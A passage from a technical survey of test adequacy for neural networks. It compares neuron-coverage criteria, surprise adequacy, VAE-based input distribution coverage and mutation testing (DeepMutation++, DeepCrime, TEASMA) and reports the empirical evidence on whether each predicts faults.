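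Their main study compared only test sets of the same size. It used nine pairs of datasets and networks, including image classifiers, steering networks and a speech recogniser. Each pair had 500 test sets with a random mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. The study used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the sets with more coverage also had a larger share of adversarial inputs. This correlation is +1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

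With several ways of making adversarial inputs, there were 29 cases for each criterion. These are the results for k-multisection coverage and for strong activation coverage, which did best of the five neuron-based criteria:

| Correlation | k-multisection | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, moderate or stronger (0.4 or more) | 1 | 5 |
| Positive, weak | 6 | 9 |
| Not statistically significant | 9 | 12 |
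| Negative | 13 | 3 |

The correlation could change sign even for a single network. On one steering network, strong activation coverage correlated at 0.53 with the share of adversarial inputs when these had part of the view blocked, but at −0.65 when they had altered lighting. A tester who doesn't know in advance which kind of failure to expect therefore can't tell whether high coverage is good or bad.

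Strong activation coverage seems to respond to how unusual an input is. On a CIFAR-10 network, its correlation was 0.72 for a simple attack that makes fairly large changes to the image and 0.14 for an attack designed to change the image as little as possible. Both attacks aim to produce wrong answers, but inputs from the second are much more like ordinary data for the network.

Chen and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of the main study because of the computation it requires. They tried it on one network with 200 test sets and found a correlation of −0.54. The most promising of the seven criteria in the main study was a form of surprise coverage, which compares the network's internal activity on each test with its activity on the training data.

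Counting wrong answers instead of adversarial inputs gave similar results. With ordinary inputs only, none of the correlations reached 0.4, and about three quarters were not statistically significant. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because random sets of 1,000 ordinary images all have nearly the same failure rate, which left little variation for any criterion to predict. Even for a network that gets a third of its images wrong, the rate would typically vary by only about 1.5 percentage points from one set to the next.

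Code coverage is not a strong predictor of failures in conventional software either. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness among test suites of the same size. But a programmer can at least look at an unexecuted line of code to see where the next test is needed, which isn't possible with an inactive neuron. Because SMIRK's developers had recorded each pedestrian's position, they could see that their pedestrian detector did badly at the edge of the frame. A list of inactive neurons would not have given them those positions.

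### Neural Coverage and its critics

Yuan and colleagues (2023) responded to the weaknesses of earlier criteria with a new one called Neural Coverage. They objected to dividing continuous outputs at arbitrary thresholds and to treating neurons as independent of each other. Neural Coverage has no thresholds to set. It measures how widely the outputs of a layer vary across the tests, and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons,

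coverage of the layer = (1/m²) Σ |cov(i, j)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neurons i and j, and cov(i, j) is the covariance of their outputs. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean output. Adding up the layers gives the figure for the whole network. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, Neural Coverage did better than the other criteria.

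*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that a measure based on the variance of neuron outputs isn't a coverage criterion, because it can fall when testers add tests. Suppose a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the first two tests.

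Yuan and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem, and proposed ignoring any test that doesn't raise the figure. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the method ignores the other two and the figure stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the figure starts at 25, and adding the other two raises it to 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times. The lowest result was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and up to 10.42% below on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

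Neural Coverage also has no maximum. A developer who measures 0.7 can't tell whether testing is nearly complete or has barely started, and so can't use the criterion to decide when to stop. Adding up the layers is also a problem, because the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every case Kim and colleagues examined. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

Two of these critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped develop surprise coverage, a rival criterion. Their work on it doesn't affect the objections about order and falling coverage, which anyone can check with four numbers.

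Kim and colleagues also question the usual way of judging coverage criteria. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a good criterion should score adversarial test sets higher than ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues reply that a test set of unusual cases may find many failures and still leave most normal conditions untested. Such a set should have low coverage, just as a single test that exposes a bug in a conventional program covers little of the code.

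This argument also limits what can be concluded from Chen and colleagues' correlations. They are strong evidence against the claim researchers had used to promote the criteria, that higher coverage means more wrong answers. But a broad test set might reveal more distinct faults without producing more wrong answers, and Chen and colleagues did not group the wrong answers by cause. Kim and colleagues would rather compare criteria on networks with real faults or with deliberately planted ones, as in mutation testing. They note that nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of real faults.

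### Language models

Most of this research used image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the criteria to language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They also separated the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs more directly. From 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, they made one set of altered copies that changed the model's answer and another set, with similar kinds of alterations, that did not. In a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left the answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it.

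Both sets raised coverage by almost the same amount. In models like Llama 2, which generate text one word at a time, strong activation coverage rose by 21.8 percentage points with the harmless copies and 22.6 with the harmful ones. Across the criteria, the harmful copies added only about 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones. The difference was often statistically significant but far too small for a tester to tell a test set full of errors from one full of harmless typing mistakes.

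The threshold also had a large effect on coverage. For the same texts, BERT's neuron coverage was 83% with a threshold of 0.75 and 100% with a threshold of 0.25, where no additional test could have raised it.

The criteria were better at detecting repetition. Ren and colleagues took a small selection of texts and filled a test set with slightly altered copies of them, then made a larger set in the same way. A criterion passed if its score was highest for the original texts, second highest for the larger set of copies and lowest for the smaller set. The criteria passed in 26 of 33 classification cases. On Llama 2, for example, strong activation coverage was 45% for the original texts and 27% for the same number of altered copies. In a similar experiment, scores were usually higher for tests drawn from two categories than for the same number drawn from one.

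This suggests a modest use for neuron coverage as a warning that a large test set contains little variety, though it doesn't measure variety precisely. The experiment with copies follows a design by Yuan and colleagues. Kim and colleagues had criticised that design because copies of a well-chosen sample can keep most of the variety of the full set. They picked 100 CIFAR-10 images from different clusters and added random noise to make a full-sized test set. The network's internal activity on this set was very similar to its activity on the original 10,000 images.

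### Using coverage to guide the search for failures

A coverage criterion that doesn't show when to stop testing may still be useful for choosing what to test next. Coverage-guided fuzzing, an established way of testing conventional software, makes a small change to an existing input, runs the software on it, and keeps the new input if it reaches code that no earlier input has reached. Kept inputs become starting points for further changes. Tools such as TensorFuzz and DeepHunter apply the method to neural networks, using coverage of the network's internal activity in place of code coverage. Neural Coverage's lack of a maximum matters less here, because the fuzzer only checks whether the figure has gone up. Kim and colleagues accept this as a reasonable use, but point out that it is still a problem if the figure can fall.

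Pei and colleagues' test generator combines coverage with a direct search for disagreement between networks. It starts with an image that several networks all assign to the same class c, picks one network j, and adjusts the pixels to increase

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · out(n, x),

where the sum covers all the networks except j, and Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The first two terms keep the other networks' answers the same while pushing network j towards a different one. The last term pushes up the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each goal counts.

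Pei and colleagues measured the effect of the coverage goal by setting λ₂ to zero, which turns the goal off. With the goal on, they found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements in three runs with handwritten digits, but the inputs were 7% to 30% more varied by their measure. They prefer the more varied inputs, since many disagreements may have the same cause. However, they measured variety by how much the pixels had changed from the starting image, and an image that has changed more does not necessarily reveal a different fault.

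Later results were less encouraging. According to Chen and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2019) studied two datasets and concluded that searching directly for adversarial inputs may do more to find errors than structural coverage does. Kim and colleagues report that Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that increasing neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs, and that coverage can correlate negatively with fault detection. For language models, Ren and colleagues report that coverage guidance increased the number of adversarial examples by less than 5%. Calculating coverage for a model with billions of weights takes considerable computing time, which a tester could use for a more direct search.

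Natural-looking inputs matter because developers have to decide which failures to fix. Pei and colleagues restricted their image changes to effects such as different lighting, a partly blocked view or dirt on the lens. This makes the failures easier to interpret, but it requires someone to list the conditions worth simulating.

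## Coverage of the input distribution

Testers who have a list of operating conditions can count how many combinations of those conditions the tests include, without looking inside the network. If they have no list, they can use software to compare the tests with the training data, or to learn from that data which features to count.

### Combinations of listed attributes

If testers describe each scene by eight attributes, such as the light, the rain and the pedestrian's distance, and divide each attribute into four classes, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 full combinations, far too many to test. Two attributes can be chosen in only 28 ways, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of classes, for a total of 448 pairs. Pairwise coverage is the share of these pairs that occur in at least one test, and each test covers 28 of them.

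Sixteen tests could cover all 448 pairs only if no pair occurred twice. This is impossible with more than five attributes of this kind, so full pairwise coverage takes somewhat more than 16 tests. The same count works for larger groups of attributes, under the general name of t-way coverage. With k attributes of v values each, the number of combinations to cover is

C(k, t) · vᵗ,

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes from k. For t = 3, the eight attributes have 3,584 combinations, and covering them takes at least 64 tests.

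If a pair of values always causes a failure, a test set with full pairwise coverage will contain at least one test that fails. Like SMIRK's 25 scenarios, such a set can still miss failures that need three values at once. A set of 24 tests can include at most 37.5% of the three-way combinations.

Even for pairs, the guarantee is weaker for a neural network than for a conventional program. A program with a faulty rule for children in heavy rain would usually fail every time. A network might detect nine out of ten such children, so a single test would miss the problem 90% of the time. Testers would need 29 tests of that pair for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but pairwise coverage counts the pair as covered after one. It also gives a pair that occurs every day the same weight as one that occurs once in ten years, so testers still need the operational profile to know which gaps matter. They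 also have to remove impossible pairs, such as snow on a hot day, from the total, or coverage can never reach 100%.

### Relations between objects

A list of attributes describes traffic poorly. For example, "two cars and a cyclist" leaves out whether the cyclist is between the cars or behind them. A scene graph includes this information. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) defines a scene graph as a set of nodes for the objects in a scene, joined by edges for the spatial relationships between them.

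*S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) uses scene graphs to measure how well a driving dataset covers the situations that matter. If inputs with the same graph count as one class, a single frame of a cyclist between two lorries adds as much coverage as ten thousand frames of an empty motorway.

The result depends on what the graph includes. If it records distances only as "near" or "far", a pedestrian five metres away may look the same as one at fifteen metres. If it has no node for weather, fog and sunshine fall into the same class. Software must also extract the graph from sensor data, and its recognition mistakes cause errors in the coverage figure. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* notes that the right objects and relationships depend on the task, and that few open-source generators are easy to use for this purpose without adaptation.

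Other measures take account of how the vehicle moves. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines sensor readings with a calculation of where the vehicle could go, given its current state and dynamics, and counts only the surroundings that could affect it. In a study of two automated vehicles in two simulators, coverage had a strong positive correlation with the number of crashes found. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) also reports a strong correlation between its measures of a test suite's diversity and coverage and the number of bugs found in simulation. It plots the suite on a two-dimensional map so that testers can see where tests are sparse. Both studies judged tests by the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which bears more directly on safety than a network's wrong outputs.

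### How unfamiliar each test is

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced surprise adequacy, the measure that surprise coverage is based on. They expected networks to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and argued that a good test set should range from familiar inputs to fairly unfamiliar ones.

For each input, they record the outputs of a chosen set of neurons, usually one layer, as a list of numbers called an activation trace. The likelihood version of surprise adequacy estimates how common traces like this one are in the training data. It places a small bell-shaped curve K around each of the N training traces, averages the curves to get a density f, and takes the negative logarithm:

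f(x) = (1/N) Σ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)), surprise(x) = −log f(x),

where a(x) is the trace of the new input and a(xᵢ) is the trace of training input i. A rare trace has a low density and so a high surprise value.

The distance version works only for networks that sort inputs into classes. It is the ratio

surprise(x) = d₁ / d₂,

where d₁ is the distance from the new trace to the closest training trace in the class the network chose, and d₂ is the distance from that training trace to the closest one in any other class. Suppose the network labels an image "cat", the closest training cat is 3 units away, and that cat is 6 units from the closest image of anything else. The surprise value is 0.5. An image 9 units from the same cat would have a value of 1.5. Neither version requires anyone to label the new image.

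To calculate surprise coverage, a tester chooses an upper bound U, divides the range of surprise values from 0 to U into equal bins, and finds the share of bins that contain at least one test input. The bound is necessary because surprise values have no maximum. A photograph of a traffic sign would have a high surprise value for a network that classifies animals, but a tester would learn little from it about how well the network classifies animals.

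Kim and colleagues used 1,000 bins and set the upper bounds by hand. For the likelihood version, the bounds were 2,000 for a network that reads digits, 100 for one that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, and 150 and 5 for two steering networks. Coverage depends on the bound. If the tests fill every bin up to a surprise value of 1 and none above it, coverage is 100% with a bound of 1 and 50% with a bound of 2.

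The choice of layer matters just as much. Kim and colleagues measured how well surprise values separated adversarial images from ordinary ones, on a scale where 50% is random guessing and 100% is perfect. On the digit network, changing the layer reduced the score for one attack from 99.6% to 38.0%. With the likelihood version on a single CIFAR-10 layer, the score was 99.8% for one variant of a different attack and 51.9% for another variant.

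Retraining a network can by itself change the results of surprise adequacy. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) trained the same digit-recognition network 100 times from different random starting points. On adversarial images, the likelihood-based version of the measure scored between 88% and 96%. The distance-based version was more stable and averaged 97%, but its score fell to 84% on images with more realistic changes, such as altered contrast.

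Surprise also used to be slow to calculate, because the software has to compare each test with the whole training set. Weiss and colleagues cut the time for 10,000 digits from over two minutes to four seconds on one computer, and found that a random third of the training data gave almost the same results for the distance version. The likelihood calculation can occasionally fail for an input, and the software behind *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) then gives that input a surprise value of zero, the same as a completely familiar one.

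Surprise is useful as a score for individual inputs. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they included more surprising images. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (2023) extended the work to ImageNet and concluded that surprise can reliably predict whether an answer is correct. A team with a million unlabelled images could use it to decide which ones to label first. Surprise coverage is less convincing as a rule for when to stop testing, because it reduces the variety in the inputs to one number. A cat in snow and a lorry at night could have the same surprise value, so testing with only one of them would give the same coverage as testing with both.

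### Learning the features to cover

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, went back to counting combinations, but used features that software learns from the training images instead of a written list. Their method relies on a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from them. The possible values of these numbers make up the latent space. Training maximises

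E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, 1)),

where x is an image and z is its set of latent numbers. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty, with weight β, for how far the encoder's output departs from a standard bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After training, the latent numbers roughly follow this curve in each dimension, and small movements in the latent space produce small changes in the image.

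In simple images, a latent dimension can match a feature that people recognise, such as a shape's size or horizontal position. In photographs it often doesn't, but the method doesn't require anyone to interpret the dimensions.

The calculation starts by filtering out invalid inputs. Dola and colleagues mainly used a filter called likelihood regret, which measures how much better the VAE would represent an image if its encoder were trained further on that image alone. This gain is small for ordinary images but large for images unlike the training data, so the filter rejects any image whose gain exceeds a threshold.

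The encoder then converts each remaining image into latent numbers. Some dimensions have almost the same value for every image, so the method ignores them. It also drops images that lie unusually close to or far from the centre of the latent space. With five dimensions, 99.99% of the bell-shaped distribution lies between 0.25 and 5.22 units from the centre, and a tester can choose a different percentage.

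Next, the method divides each dimension into intervals that are equally likely under the bell curve. Four intervals would have boundaries at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. Each image is now a short list of intervals, much like a scene described by attributes, and

coverage = t-way combinations in the tests / feasible t-way combinations.

A combination is feasible if it includes at least one point at a permitted distance from the centre.

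Dola and colleagues illustrate this with four test images. Three show a white shape on a black background, and the fourth is all black, so the filter rejects it. Their VAE has ten dimensions, but five carry no information. The other five have four intervals each, so there are 20 intervals to cover when t = 1. The three accepted images cover 11 (55%). Two more images are enough to cover the other nine, and the decoder can generate both from points in those intervals.

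Most experiments used 20 intervals and t = 3. An encoder with six useful dimensions then has up to 160,000 combinations, and each image covers 20 of them. The largest encoder had 63 useful dimensions and about 318 million possible combinations.

### Does the figure track variety and failures?

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Dola and colleagues on a set of 737,280 artificial images of squares, ellipses and hearts, whose size, rotation and position are known exactly. They added to a test set either a batch of images with a new feature or a much larger batch with no new features. In one case, the tests contained only the two smallest sizes and coverage was 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised coverage to 70.9%, whereas adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%.

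The new feature had the larger effect in 585 of the 750 comparisons made before coverage levelled off. Rotation was the exception, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. So the measure responds more to variety than to size, at least for simple shapes.

The evidence on failures is much weaker. Dola and colleagues built sequences of 20 test sets and found correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of wrong answers. But each set contained all the tests from the previous one plus some more. Adding tests can't reduce the number of combinations covered or the number of wrong answers, so both were bound to rise together. Almost any coverage measure would have shown a high correlation in this experiment. A fairer experiment would compare test sets of the same size, as Chen and colleagues did for neuron-based criteria.

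Another experiment added batches of generated images to standard test sets and recorded how much each coverage criterion rose. Input Distribution Coverage rose by less than 1% in 5 of 25 cases, compared with 8 for distance-based surprise coverage and 19 for strong activation coverage, but its advantage in sensitivity was not statistically significant over either one.

The coverage percentage means little without the settings used to calculate it. Dola and colleagues chose 20 intervals because this kept every standard test set at or below 80% coverage, leaving room for added tests to raise the figure. With one of their VAEs, the standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits had 59% coverage, but this doesn't mean that 41% of handwriting is untested. Coverage of the same images also varied between VAEs, and was highest for those whose latent numbers followed the bell curve most closely.

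The calculation is fast enough to be practical, although the filter accounts for over 99% of the running time. Checking 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took about three hours with likelihood regret as the filter and 15 minutes with a faster one.

Testers can also measure variety without dividing the latent space. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, which introduced the clustering of failures into estimated faults, tried a measure called geometric diversity. A ready-made image network converts each test into a list of features, which becomes one row of a matrix V, and geometric diversity is the determinant of V · Vᵀ. For two tests whose feature lists have length 1 and are separated by an angle θ, this is 1 − cos²θ, which is 0 for identical tests and 1 for tests with nothing in common. In experiments on natural images, geometric diversity was a better guide to the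 number of faults than the neuron-based criteria. It can help a tester choose between two test sets of equal size, but not decide when to stop testing, because adding an exact copy of a test reduces it to zero.

### Images that could never occur

Input Distribution Coverage needs a filter because many test generators produce unrealistic images. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked three generators, including the one by Pei and colleagues, on eight networks that recognize handwritten digits or house numbers. A variational autoencoder (VAE) classified 42% of the generated images as invalid on average, and all of the images from one generator. The rejection rate varied greatly with the type of change. On handwritten digits, the VAE rejected more than 90% of the images in which Pei and colleagues' generator had blocked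 part of the view, but less than 1% of those in which it had blacked out small patches.

Invalid images can make a test set look more thorough than it is. In 72% of comparisons, they reached at least as much neuron-based coverage as valid images. In one digit-recognition network, 100 valid images activated 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 81%. Invalid images also waste the time of developers who sort through the resulting failures.

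When Dola and colleagues made the generator favour images to which the VAE assigned a high likelihood during the search, the generator produced 5.6 times as many valid failures on handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. The average time to produce one fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

However, two filters can disagree widely about which inputs are valid. For images that a second generator made from handwritten digits, the VAE rejected 36% to 46% on three networks and less than 1% on the fourth, while another type of model, PixelCNN++, rejected all of them. Both filters had scored almost perfectly on the same check, but that check was to separate digits from pictures of clothing, which is much easier than deciding whether a badly smudged 7 still counts as a 7.

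People's judgement is a better standard for whether test images are realistic. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, which searches a VAE's latent space for test images, reports that the space matches well with what people consider realistic. This is encouraging for generators that produce all their images with a decoder rather than altering pixels and filtering the results.

In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues used this approach to generate tests as well as to calculate coverage. They choose points in the latent space that together include the required combinations of intervals, and limit the points' distance from the centre to pick rare inputs. The decoder then converts the points into images. Dola reports in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* that the resulting tests reach 100% coverage and that the method is efficient compared with other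 generators. The 100% coverage is expected, since CIT4DNN builds its tests to satisfy this kind of criterion.

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN looks for rare inputs, which may not cause failures, instead of the network's weaknesses. The objection is fair if the aim is to find as many failures as possible, but it matters less if the aim is to spread tests across the whole range of inputs.

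A more serious problem is that "rare" here means rare in the training data. A VAE trained on SMIRK's evenly spread pedestrians would treat all their speeds, angles and distances as about equally common, even if some are rare on real roads.

### Conditions missing from the data

A VAE can learn only features that vary in its training data. If a fleet recorded all its images in summer, no latent dimension would represent snow, and the tests could reach 100% coverage without including a snowy road. If a tester added snowy roads, the filter might well reject them as invalid, and coverage would stay the same.

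Dola and colleagues argue that a VAE can represent combinations of features that no single training image contains. Suppose the data include cyclists by day and cars at night, but no cyclists at night. The latent space might still have a region for cyclists at night, and testers would notice if no test fell in it. This is an advantage over comparing the tests with the training images one by one. But their experiment with shapes doesn't show how the method handles gaps in the training data, because they left features out of the tests and trained the VAE on images with every shape, size and position.

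An engineer can add "snow" to a written list of conditions before anyone has photographed any, and the coverage figure will immediately show the gap. Such a list works best together with a learned latent space, because the list covers conditions that people can foresee and the latent space covers variation within the data that nobody thought to name.

Neither shows how much is still missing from both. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, can help if testers have sorted a large number of recorded events into classes, for example by their scene graphs. The chance that the next event belongs to a class not yet seen is approximately

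N₁ / N,

where N is the number of recorded events and N₁ is the number of classes that occurred exactly once.

If a fleet has recorded 50,000 encounters with other road users, and 600 classes occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter belongs to an unrecorded class is 600/50,000, or 1.2%. A car with ten such encounters an hour would meet a class missing from the data about once every eight hours. The formula works because, if one encounter were removed from the records at random, the chance that no other encounter belonged to its class would be exactly 600 in 50,000. The next new encounter is in almost the same position, since it is compared with 50,000 others instead of 49,999.

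The estimate assumes that events are independent and that future driving resembles past driving. Video frames are not independent. One strange event that lasts ten seconds can fill a hundred frames with the same scene graph, so its class no longer counts as seen only once, and the estimate comes out far too low. Testers should therefore count separate events rather than frames. Future driving will also differ from past driving if the data come from a single summer and the car will be used in winter.

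The figure also depends on how finely the testers divide the classes. If their scene graphs leave out the weather, the first scene in fog will not count as new. If the classes are very fine, more scenes will count as new, but most of the "unseen" classes may be harmless rearrangements of parked cars.

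## Mutation testing and predicting which test sets find faults

High coverage shows that a test set is varied, but not that it would expose a fault. Mutation testing checks its ability to expose faults more directly. A tester makes altered copies of the network, called mutants, and runs the tests on both the mutants and the original. A test kills a mutant if the original gets it right and the mutant gets it wrong. If many mutants survive, the tests may well miss real faults too.

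The small network used earlier to illustrate neuron coverage shows the difference. Three tests activated all six of its neurons. Suppose the network's answer is whichever of b1, b2 and b3 has the largest output, so its answers to the three tests are b2, b2 and b3. If we make a mutant by fixing b1's output at zero, all three answers stay the same, because b1 was never the largest. The mutant survives despite 100% neuron coverage. The input (2, 7) would kill it, because b1, b2 and b3 then output 35, 20 and 30 in the original network, so the original's answer is b1 and the mutant's is b3.

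### Changing the weights or changing the training

A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of change. DeepMutation, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2018, has operators for trained networks and others for the training process. Its successor, DeepMutation++, works only on trained networks. For ordinary image classifiers it has eight operators:

- Two change weights, by adding random noise or by shuffling the weights of a neuron.
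- Three change neurons, by blocking a neuron's output, reversing its sign or swapping two neurons.
- Three change layers, by removing, adding or duplicating one.

The tool discards any mutant whose accuracy is less than 90% of the original's. It also discards any mutant that gets wrong more than 20% of the inputs the original got right, because mutants that are easy to kill would inflate the score.

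DeepCrime, which Humbatova and colleagues released in 2021, changes the training data or the training program and then trains the network again. Its 24 operators come from studies of real mistakes, based on developers' forum posts, bug reports and interviews. They include mislabelling or deleting some of the data, lowering the learning rate and changing the loss function, the formula whose value training is meant to minimise. Training is partly random, so two networks trained in the same way will disagree on some inputs even without a mutation. DeepCrime therefore trains the original and each mutant several times and uses a statistical test to decide whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

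This retraining takes a long time. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) reports timings for both tools on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Mutation analysis took under 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and over 123 hours with DeepCrime, more than 150 times as long.

Running the mutants takes time as well. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) cites an experiment in which running nearly 5,000 mutants on 10,000 tests each took a powerful server about three weeks. Ahmed and Makedonski reduced the number of mutants by up to 55.6% by choosing operator settings more carefully, and the remaining mutants were typically as hard to kill and as similar to real faults as before. Even with its running time halved, DeepCrime would be far slower than DeepMutation++.

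### One test set, three scores

The mutation score depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with four images of handwritten digits (3, 5, 3 and 7). The original network classifies all four correctly. One mutant gets the first two wrong, and another gets all four wrong.

The standard mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one test kills. Here the tests kill both mutants, so the score is 2/2 = 1.

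DeepMutation's formula counts classes. For each mutant, it counts the digits that the mutant misread at least once, then divides the total by the number of mutants times the number of classes. The first mutant misread two digits (3 and 5) and the second misread three (3, 5 and 7), so the score is

(2 + 3) / (2 × 10) = 0.25.

The test set contained only three of the ten digits, so the score could not have been higher than 0.3. Unlike the standard formula, this one gives a lower score when digits are missing.

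A third formula averages the share of mutants that each test kills. The first two images kill both mutants and the other two kill one each, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75. This average doesn't tend to rise as a test set grows. In experiments by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, it had almost no correlation with the number of faults found. They used DeepMutation's formula for their main results.

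### Counting a network's faults

Researchers must count faults before they can check whether a mutation score predicts whether tests find them. For this count, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use the clusters of similar failures from *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*. A ready-made image network turns each misclassified image into 512 numbers, and the method adds two more, for the correct class and the class that the tested network chose. The method then compresses these lists, groups images whose compressed lists are similar, and drops images that fit into no group.

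If a cluster represents one fault, retraining on part of it should fix the rest. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* tests this on two CIFAR-10 networks, using the ten largest clusters for each. Each network was retrained with 85% of one cluster added to its training data, then tested on the other 15%. The original networks had misclassified all the images in these clusters. After retraining, they classified an average of 67% and 69% of the held-out images correctly, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The images in a cluster therefore seem to share a cause, although the causes of different clusters overlap.

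Engineers can sometimes see the cause. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes clusters from a network that classifies gaze direction. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze angle was close to the boundary between two classes.

The choice of clustering algorithm can greatly change the result. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) measured the share of known faulty scenarios that the clusters recovered in six networks. With the same image features and compression, the average was 4.2% for k-means and 76.7% for DBSCAN. HDBSCAN, which Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use on different features, recovered 37.5%.

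The number of clusters is also hard to interpret. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* found 85 clusters for a digit-recognition network that was 88% accurate. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found 307 for a network of the same basic design that was 96% accurate. The more accurate network is unlikely to have over three times as many faults, so the difference probably comes from the clustering settings or the choice of images.

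### How TEASMA works

TEASMA is a method for predicting what share of these clusters a new test set would reveal, before anyone labels it. It can use any adequacy score, meaning any number intended to show how thorough a test set is. The tester follows these steps:

1. Run the network on its training data and cluster the inputs it gets wrong.
2. Draw many random subsets of the training data, 300 of each size in the published experiments. Keep adding larger and smaller sizes until the subsets range from finding almost none of the clusters to finding almost all of them.
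3. Calculate two numbers for each subset. One is the adequacy score, such as the mutation score. The other is the fault detection rate, which is the number of clusters with at least one image in the subset divided by the total number of clusters.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the fault detection rate from the adequacy score. The candidates are a straight line, a quadratic curve, an exponential curve and a regression tree, which divides the scores into ranges and predicts the average rate for each.
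5. Calculate the adequacy score of the new test set and use the regression to predict its fault detection rate, with a 95% prediction interval. The tester can be cautious and use the lower end of the interval.

If the predicted rate is high enough, people label the test set and use it to check the network's accuracy. The earlier steps don't require labels because a mutant counts as killed when its answer differs from the original network's.

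The regression is necessary because the same mutation score can indicate very different fault detection rates for different networks. A score of 0.8 corresponded to a rate of about 0.8 for a network that classifies clothes, but only about 0.2 for one that reads house numbers. Testers have to repeat the procedure whenever they update the network.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues evaluated TEASMA on eight combinations of seven network designs and six image datasets. They tried four adequacy scores: the mutation score from DeepMutation++ mutants, two versions of surprise coverage, and Input Distribution Coverage. For each combination, they drew random subsets of the standard test set and compared the predicted fault detection rates with the actual ones.

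| Adequacy score | Lowest R² | Actual rate relative to prediction | Average error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.94 | 0.95 to 1.23 times | 0.09 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.67 times | 0.17 |
| Input Distribution Coverage | 0.90 | 1.10 to 1.62 times | 0.18 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 0.79 | 1.48 to 8.32 times | Not calculated |

R² measures how closely the points follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. It can be high even if every prediction is too low by the same factor, so the third column also matters. The root mean square error (RMSE) is a typical size for the error, with extra weight on large errors. If the rate predicted from the mutation score is 0.70, the actual rate would typically be around 0.6 to 0.8.

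Most of the predictions were too low, which is safer than too high. For Input Distribution Coverage, which ignores the network under test, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues suggest this happens because networks make more mistakes on test data than on their training data, so the same coverage goes with more failures on test data. The mutation score was more accurate but took about eight times as long to calculate.

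### How much of this is just size?

The subsets varied in size, which alone would make higher scores correlate with more faults, as in the earlier coverage experiments. On the training subsets, all four scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.98 with the fault detection rate. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* compared test sets of the same size and in most cases found no significant correlation between surprise coverage and the number of faults.

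A tester can estimate the effect of size without making any mutants. If a cluster contains m of the N training images, the chance that n random draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ.

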